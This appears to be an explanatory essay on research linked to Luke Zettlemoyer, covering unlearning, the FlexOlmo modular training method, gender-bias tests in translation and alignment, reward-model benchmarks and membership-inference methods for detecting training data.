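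Even a thin layer of alignment training can be useful, because most people use a model without modifying it, and a company that keeps the weights on its own servers can keep the layer in place. A thousand examples also won't necessarily bring out any ability someone wants. Random rewards did not improve Llama, apparently because it had no suitable existing behavior to strengthen. If a dangerous skill depends on knowledge missing from the pretraining data, an outsider has to supply that knowledge, which takes more work. For open models, the choice of pretraining data is therefore probably a more durable safeguard than refusals, though a developer has to make that choice before knowing everything the model will be able to do.

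### Removing data afterwards

Unlearning methods adjust a finished model to take out unwanted training material, which is the problem Zettlemoyer's lecture raised. Shi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, with Zettlemoyer among the co-authors, tested eight of them on news articles and the Harry Potter books, using six criteria:

- The model no longer recites the text.
- It can't answer questions about the text. For the news articles, GPT-4 wrote questions that common knowledge alone would not answer.
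- Nobody can tell from the model that the text was ever in its training data.
- The model stays good at everything else.
- The method still works when there is a lot to remove.
- It still works after several requests in a row.

Most of the methods reduced recitation and knowledge to some extent, but only one avoided serious leaks about what had been in the training data. The methods also often damaged the model's general abilities and worked poorly for large or repeated removals.

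An alternative is to keep risky text out of the parameters from the start. *SILO Language Models* (2023), also from Zettlemoyer's group, describes a model trained only on permissively licensed text, with a searchable store of other text beside it. At each step the software looks up passages in the store that resemble the current one and mixes the words that followed them into the model's prediction:

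p(next token) = λ · p(store) + (1 − λ) · p(model)

Here λ sets how much weight the store gets. The developer can trace a prediction to particular sentences and honour an owner's objection by deleting the text from the store. But without the store, the model did poorly on subjects that its licensed text didn't cover. A developer who published only the parameters would release the weaker part of the system, and publishing the store too would mean distributing the risky text itself.

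### FlexOlmo

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, put each owner's data into a separate part of the model instead. This is the most developed version so far of the shared model-building that Zettlemoyer's AI2050 project proposes. It works as follows:

1. A developer trains an ordinary model on public text and publishes it. Shi and colleagues used 7 billion parameters and a trillion tokens.
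2. Each data owner downloads this model and makes a second copy of its feedforward layers, the parts that process each token separately. The owner freezes everything from the public model and trains only the copy, on private data. The copy becomes that owner's expert.
3. The owner runs sample documents through an embedder, a program that turns a text into a list of numbers, and averages the results. The average, after some further training, becomes the expert's router vector, a numerical summary of what its data is like.
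4. The owners hand over their experts and vectors but none of their documents. The developer stacks the vectors to form a router, which decides which experts handle each token.

If x is the model's internal representation of a token and rᵢ is the vector for expert Mᵢ, the router scores each expert by rᵢ · x and picks the highest scorers, four out of eight in the largest version. The layer's output is

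y = Σ wᵢ Mᵢ(x)

summed over the chosen experts, with weights wᵢ that grow with the scores. To remove an owner's data, the developer deletes one expert and one vector, without any retraining. No other parameter has learned from that data. The one exception is an optional last step, in which the developer tunes the whole router on public documents that resemble each private set, so a faint trace of what the private data was like could remain.

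Each expert is trained alongside the same frozen public model because experts trained freely diverge and then combine badly. Learning to work with the same frozen model also makes the experts compatible with one another. Without this step, and before any router tuning, the score on Math2, the average of two mathematics benchmarks, was 19.3 instead of 51.5.

Zettlemoyer's lecture uses Math2 as its main example, with rounded scores of 8 for the public model, 50 for the math expert and 51 for the combined model. Those figures come from a version with four experts, counting the public one. Shi and colleagues also give results for eight:

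| Math2 score | Public model | Math expert alone | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four experts | 8.1 | 50.4 | 50.7 |
| Eight experts | 8.2 | 53.1 | 48.5 |

In the four-expert version, the combined model gained 42.6 points over the public model and the math expert alone gained 42.3, a difference too small to be meaningful. The combined model's advantage is that it stays good at other tasks. On five tasks that mostly involve answering questions about a text or from general knowledge, the public model scored 58.8, the math expert 46.3, and the combined model 59.8. With eight experts, however, the combined model scored 4.6 points below the math expert on Math2, so adding more owners may lower performance.

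Keeping the data apart also has a drawback. The four-expert FlexOlmo averaged 47.8 across all the tests, while a conventional model of the same type, trained on all the data together with about twice the computing power, averaged 51.5. A conventional model trained with the same computing power as FlexOlmo but half the data averaged 46.3.

When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and hardly changed on unrelated tasks. A publisher who withdraws permission would want this result. It is less reassuring for safety, because removing the data doesn't necessarily remove the skill. The public model, which was trained without news articles, scored 76.0 at writing news, compared with 80.7 for the full eight-expert model.

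Shi and colleagues suggest turning on an expert trained on toxic text for research into detecting toxicity, and turning it off for the general public. Once the weights are public, each user can turn the expert on or off. But a developer could publish the model without the sensitive expert and give the complete version only to vetted researchers, which an ordinary model doesn't allow. The experiments didn't test this approach on a dangerous skill, since the seven private datasets stood for things like news, fiction, code and academic papers.

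Owners also have to consider whether someone could recover their documents from the expert they hand over. Shi and colleagues took 10,000 documents from the math data, gave the model the first 32 tokens of each and had it generate ten continuations. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original. They extracted 0.7% of the documents from FlexOlmo with the math expert, 1.6% from an ordinary model trained on the same data and 0.1% from one that wasn't trained on it. The 0.7% is for the experts working together. Someone with the weights could run the math expert with only the public one, which might reveal more.

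For sensitive data they recommend differential privacy, a training method that adds noise so that no single document can noticeably change the result. They didn't test it with FlexOlmo, and the noise usually makes a model less accurate. One of the open questions in Zettlemoyer's closing slides is whether FlexOlmo can offer strong privacy guarantees without performing worse.

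## Tests of bias, reward models and hidden training data

Zettlemoyer has also helped develop tests that outsiders can run on finished models. Some need only a model's answers, while others need its output probabilities. Researchers needed the training data to check whether one of the tests worked.

### Gender in translation

Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, built a test called WinoMT from 3,888 English sentences about people in various jobs and roles. In nearly all of them a pronoun gives away one person's gender. An example is "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation." Here "her" means the doctor, so the doctor is a woman. English has one word for doctors of either sex, but a Spanish translation has to choose between "el doctor" and "la doctora". The test works as follows:

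1. The system translates the sentence. Suppose the Spanish has "el doctor" and "la enfermera", a male doctor and a female nurse.
2. An alignment program matches the English words to the Spanish ones and pairs "the doctor" with "el doctor".
3. A grammar tool reads the gender of the Spanish words. They are masculine and the doctor is a woman, so the sentence counts as an error.

Accuracy is the share of sentences in which the person keeps the right gender. The first gap measure, ΔG, is the F1 score for men minus the F1 score for women, where

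F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For women, precision is the share of feminine translations that are correct, and recall is the share of women who get a feminine translation. Suppose a system translates references to 100 men and 100 women, and uses masculine forms for 90 of the men and 60 of the women. Its accuracy is 65%. F1 is 72 for men and 53 for women, so ΔG is about 19 points.

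The second measure, ΔS, is the score on roles that fit the stereotype, such as a female nurse, minus the score on roles that go against it, such as a male receptionist. The stereotypes are based on US employment statistics. The paper defines ΔS with F1, but its published code uses accuracy, as *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?* (Kappl, 2025) points out.

In 2019 the team tested four commercial systems and two academic ones on up to eight languages. Accuracy ranged from 28.9% (SYSTRAN into Ukrainian) to 74.1% (Microsoft into German), and every system did better on stereotypical roles. Adding "pretty" before the women's job titles and "handsome" before the men's raised Google's accuracy in Spanish from 53.1% to 63.5%, so stereotyped adjectives partly offset the system's stereotypes about jobs.

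Native speakers who checked a sample of the automatic gender labels agreed with 87% of them, and with each other 90% of the time. The test sentences are artificial, and Stanovsky and colleagues warn that a developer could easily tune a system to pass the test. Some job titles, such as the Spanish "sastre" (tailor), have only one form, so a correct translation can count as a mistake.

Kappl translated 288 of the sentences into German and tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, beside five translation systems. The results for Spanish were:

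| System | 2019, from English: accuracy / ΔG / ΔS | 2025, from German: accuracy / ΔG / ΔS |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 53.1 / 23.4 / 21.3 | 66.8 / 11.9 / 15.6 |
| Microsoft | 47.3 / 36.8 / 23.2 | 62.0 / 16.8 / 11.1 |
| Amazon | 59.4 / 15.4 / 22.3 | 72.7 / 5.2 / 6.8 |
| SYSTRAN | 45.6 / 46.3 / 15.0 | 94.1 / 0.1 / 6.6 |
| DeepL | not tested | 83.1 / 6.4 / 5.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | not tested | 95.8 / 1.7 / −0.8 |

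The German test is easier, so the two columns don't measure progress. German job titles already carry the gender ("die Managerin" is a female manager), so the system only has to keep it. Google still got a third of them wrong. GPT-4o-mini had the highest accuracy in all seven target languages, though only 55.4% in Russian. Some of the errors come from the alignment program, which worked poorly on German sentences.

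Using a language model for translation doesn't by itself solve the problem. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) reports that on WinoMT, Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 gave the right gender to 70.2% of the men and 9.9% of the women in roles that went against the stereotype. Accuracy on women rose from 23.3% to 52.0% in TowerInstruct, a translation model tuned to follow instructions.

Part of the bias may come from poor comprehension. *Hearing to Translate* (2025) describes a spoken version of the test, in which systems that had more trouble with the gender of the person a pronoun referred to also tended to rely more on stereotypes (a correlation of 0.54). If so, models that understand sentences better should be less biased, even without work aimed at bias. But better comprehension only helps when the sentence contains a clue to the person's gender. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless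 Language* (2026) covers translation from Basque, in which sentences often contain no such clue. Either gender is then a fair translation of any one sentence, so the test compares the overall split between masculine and feminine translations with employment statistics.

Newer models still show stereotypes in other tasks. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) reports how often ten models assigned a stereotyped phrase to the opposite gender. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.311 for assigning feminine phrases to men and 0.013 for assigning masculine phrases to women. Mistral Small 4 showed the opposite pattern. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 showed no significant difference, but their scores were all around 0.1, so they rarely departed from the stereotype for either gender.

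### Bias that alignment makes worse

Most bias tests compare men with women. In *The Root Shapes the Fruit* (2024), which appeared at a fairness conference in 2025, Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues instead studied bias against transgender, nonbinary and other gender-diverse people. They tested 16 public models, covering two sizes each of Llama and Pythia (a fully open family) at four stages of training. They gave each model 90,000 openings such as "Alex is genderfluid and", had it write five continuations of each, and used a classifier to judge whether the text showed negative regard for the person.

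The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the text was negative about gender-diverse people than about people with a binary gender. "Preferences" means direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

| Model | Pretrained only | After example answers | After preferences | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
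| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 | 14.6 | 10.9 | 14.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 15.5 |
| Llama 7B | 7.0 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama 13B | 3.9 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 13.1 |

The full sequence widened the gap in three of the four models and more than tripled it in Llama 13B, although the training data was supposed to make the models helpful and harmless.

The classifier is a weak point. In one example, Llama 13B after DPO wrote about a bigender person who feared that her bosses would fire her, and the classifier rated the text over 90% likely to be negative. A story about discrimination can be sympathetic, so some of the increase may only mean that the models wrote sadder stories.

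A second experiment avoids the classifier. It uses 15,600 pairs of stigmatising sentences that differ only in the group they name. For each sentence y after a question x, the team computed the reward implicit in DPO,

r(x, y) = log [p(y | x) after alignment / p(y | x) before alignment]

and recorded which sentence of the pair scored higher. An even-handed model would pick the gender-diverse group half the time. The aligned models picked it in 50.7% to 91.5% of pairs, and Llama 13B after both kinds of training had the highest rate.

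Ovalle and colleagues connect this with the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, since biases from pretraining seem to survive alignment. Their figures give that only modest support. The starting model's leaning correlated weakly with the aligned model's choices in Llama (0.08 to 0.21), and not at all or negatively in Pythia. The first table suggests that alignment also added bias. One possible source is Reddit debate in the preference data, the same kind of text that OPT's developers blamed for that model's toxicity, but the team didn't isolate its effect. They ask developers to release the starting model, the preference data, the reward model and the fine-tuning details.

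### Judging the judges

Many developers train a separate reward model from people's choices between two answers. The usual training loss, as *BaseReward* (2025) gives it, is

−log σ(r(better answer) − r(worse answer))

where σ turns the difference in scores into a probability. A difference of 2 means that the reward model is 88% sure which answer people would prefer. The developer then trains the assistant to write answers that score highly. If the reward model overrates some kind of answer, training makes that kind more common, because nothing else in the process marks it as a mistake.

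*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) tests how well models judge answers to questions about images. Each of its 5,211 prompts comes with a better and a worse answer in random order. The model has to pick the better one, so guessing would score 50%.

The team made the pairs differently for each kind of task. For general requests and captions, two randomly chosen models each wrote an answer and three people compared them. The team dropped ties and cases where all three disagreed. For mathematics and specialist knowledge, one model answered each question ten times, and the team paired an answer that had the right result with one that had a wrong result. Both answers came from the same model so that style would not reveal which was better. Experts, paid $250 an hour, checked the reasoning behind the right result and found flaws in 40% of cases, which the team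 discarded. Coding, safety and short visual questions already had known answers.

| Domain | Pairs | Best score | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| General correctness | 623 | 63.5% | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| General preference | 654 | 69.0% | GPT-4o |
| Knowledge | 630 | 73.9% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Reasoning: mathematics | 514 | 68.9% | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Reasoning: coding | 582 | 65.1% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
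| Safety: bias | 508 | 94.5% | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Safety: toxicity | 500 | 60.6% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Short visual questions | 1,200 | 87.2% | Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o |
| Overall | 5,211 | 72.0% | Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet |

The bias questions show a photograph of a person and ask, for example, whether the person is rich or poor. The better answer is "unclear". The smaller of two Llama 3.2 models chose it only 20.9% of the time, far below chance, while the larger scored 52.0%. A developer who used the smaller model as a judge would be training an assistant to guess people's wealth from their looks. On the toxicity questions, where the judge had to tell whether a meme was mean, even the best model scored only about ten points above chance.

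These scores come from models of late 2024, several generations behind the current ones, so they are a poor guide to today's judges. The safety part is also narrow and doesn't test whether a judge ranks a refusal above instructions for something dangerous, which matters more for the argument about open weights. The team tested general models prompted to act as judges, so the results may not carry over to purpose-built reward models. They left the 500 meme questions out of the published benchmark because the licence on the memes forbade publishing them.

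*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports results for 16 purpose-built reward models that judge text. On StereoSet, a test of stereotyped sentences, 12 preferred the gender stereotype and none preferred its opposite. On WinoGender, one of the two collections behind WinoMT, six leaned male, four leaned female and six showed no clear lean. Three of those last six still preferred stereotypes on StereoSet, so a developer who ran only WinoGender would have missed their bias.

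Factual errors need a different kind of check, and Zettlemoyer co-wrote *FActScore* (2023), which checks a model's long answers fact by fact.

### Was this text in the training data?

When a developer publishes its training text, as Ai2 did with Dolma, anyone can search it. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, with Zettlemoyer among the co-authors, proposed a way to check when the developer keeps the data private. This is membership inference, testing whether a given text was in a model's training data. Their method, Min-K% Prob, rests on the idea that an unfamiliar text usually contains a few words that the model considers very unlikely, while a text from training contains fewer. It averages the log-probabilities of the least likely k% of tokens:

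Min-K% Prob(x) = (1/E) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The sum includes only those tokens, and E is the number of them. The team found that k = 20 worked best. A score above a chosen threshold suggests that the text was in the training data.

For two texts of ten tokens each, the method uses the two least likely tokens in each text. In the first text, these tokens have probabilities of 0.10 and 0.05, so the score is (−2.30 − 3.00)/2 = −2.65. In the second, they have probabilities of 0.01 and 0.001, so the score is (−4.61 − 6.91)/2 = −5.76. With a threshold of −4, the first text counts as seen and the second as unseen. If the other eight tokens in each text all have a probability of 0.5, averaging over all ten would give −1.08 and −1.71, a much smaller difference.

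To test the method, Shi and colleagues built WikiMIA from 394 Wikipedia articles on events from before 2017, which the models had probably seen, and 394 on events from 2023 onwards, which they couldn't have. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen seen text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one, so guessing would score 0.5. Min-K% Prob averaged 0.72 across five models, including OPT-66B, and the best earlier method averaged 0.67. They then used Min-K% Prob to check whether GPT-3 had been trained on excerpts from 100 copyrighted books in the Books3 collection. It flagged more than half of the excerpts as training data in nearly 90% of the books.

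Every seen article in WikiMIA is old and every unseen one is new, so the method might be detecting a text's age. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024), which Shi and Zettlemoyer co-wrote, tested this with Pythia models, whose training text is public and comes with a held-out portion from the same period. On Wikipedia text, Min-K% Prob scored 0.517 with the largest model. When the held-out articles were replaced with ones from August 2023 or later, it scored 0.719, almost exactly the original average.

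Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, trained a simple classifier on which words appear in a WikiMIA article, without using a language model. It identified 94.7% of the "seen" articles while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. The best method that used a model identified 43.2% at the same error rate. Their classifier also beat Min-K% Prob on the book data that Shi's team had used to set the threshold for GPT-3, where all the unseen books dated from 2023. The Books3 result is therefore weak evidence, since an older book might have passed the threshold whether or not GPT-3 had trained on it.

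Duan and colleagues leave open whether the date explains the whole result, because they couldn't reproduce the original set-up exactly. They also found higher scores on computer code (0.683). Shi's team had run one experiment without the date problem. They mixed 200 questions from each of several benchmarks into a small training set and held back 200 others from the same benchmarks. Min-K% Prob scored 0.86, but simply averaging over all tokens scored 0.84, and detection became much harder when they trained the model with a lower learning rate. So the method can find text that a model has recently and intensively trained on. Pretraining text is much harder to detect, because the model sees most texts about once among billions of others.

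Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the cleanest test so far in *CheckMIABench*. They took a Pythia checkpoint from partway through training and compared text the model had already seen with text it was due to see later. Developers shuffle the data before training, so the two sets don't differ in age or anything else. Min-K% Prob scored between 0.489 and 0.502 on five model sizes, which is no better than guessing. Wang and colleagues note that another attack can succeed, but it involves pretraining many comparison models, which takes much more compute. *Gap-K%* (2026), a newer method of the same type as Min-K% Prob, still uses WikiMIA as one of its two benchmarks.

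### What each kind of access allows

| Test | Needed to run it | What further access adds |
|---|---|---|
| WinoMT | Translations | Versions from different training stages show when the bias appears |
| Gender-diverse bias, written text | Answers from before and after alignment | The preference data may show where the bias came from |
| Gender-diverse bias, implicit reward | Token probabilities from before and after alignment | The same |
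| Multimodal RewardBench | The judge's choices | The judge's training data may explain its errors |
| Min-K% Prob | Token probabilities | The training data and its order show whether the method works |

Researchers can find many faults in a model with only paid access, and much of the evidence about translation and image judging comes from closed models. Paid access is less useful for finding causes, because companies normally sell only the finished model. Ovalle's team could see that alignment had widened the gap only because someone had published the same models at every stage of training.

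A company can provide token probabilities without releasing a model's weights. GPT-3's customers could get them in 2023, so Shi's team was able to test the model without its weights. But a company can stop providing them, while someone with the weights can always compute them. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes a method that needs only generated text, for models whose token probabilities aren't available.

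Of the three, only full openness let researchers expose a faulty test. Wang's method needs the training data, the checkpoints and the exact order of training, which Pythia and OLMo provide and Llama and Qwen do not. Min-K% Prob is meant for closed models, since anyone who has the training data has little use for it, but researchers can check it properly only on open ones. An author who suspects that a closed model was trained on their book would do better to look for passages the model can recite, or to get the developer to disclose its data.
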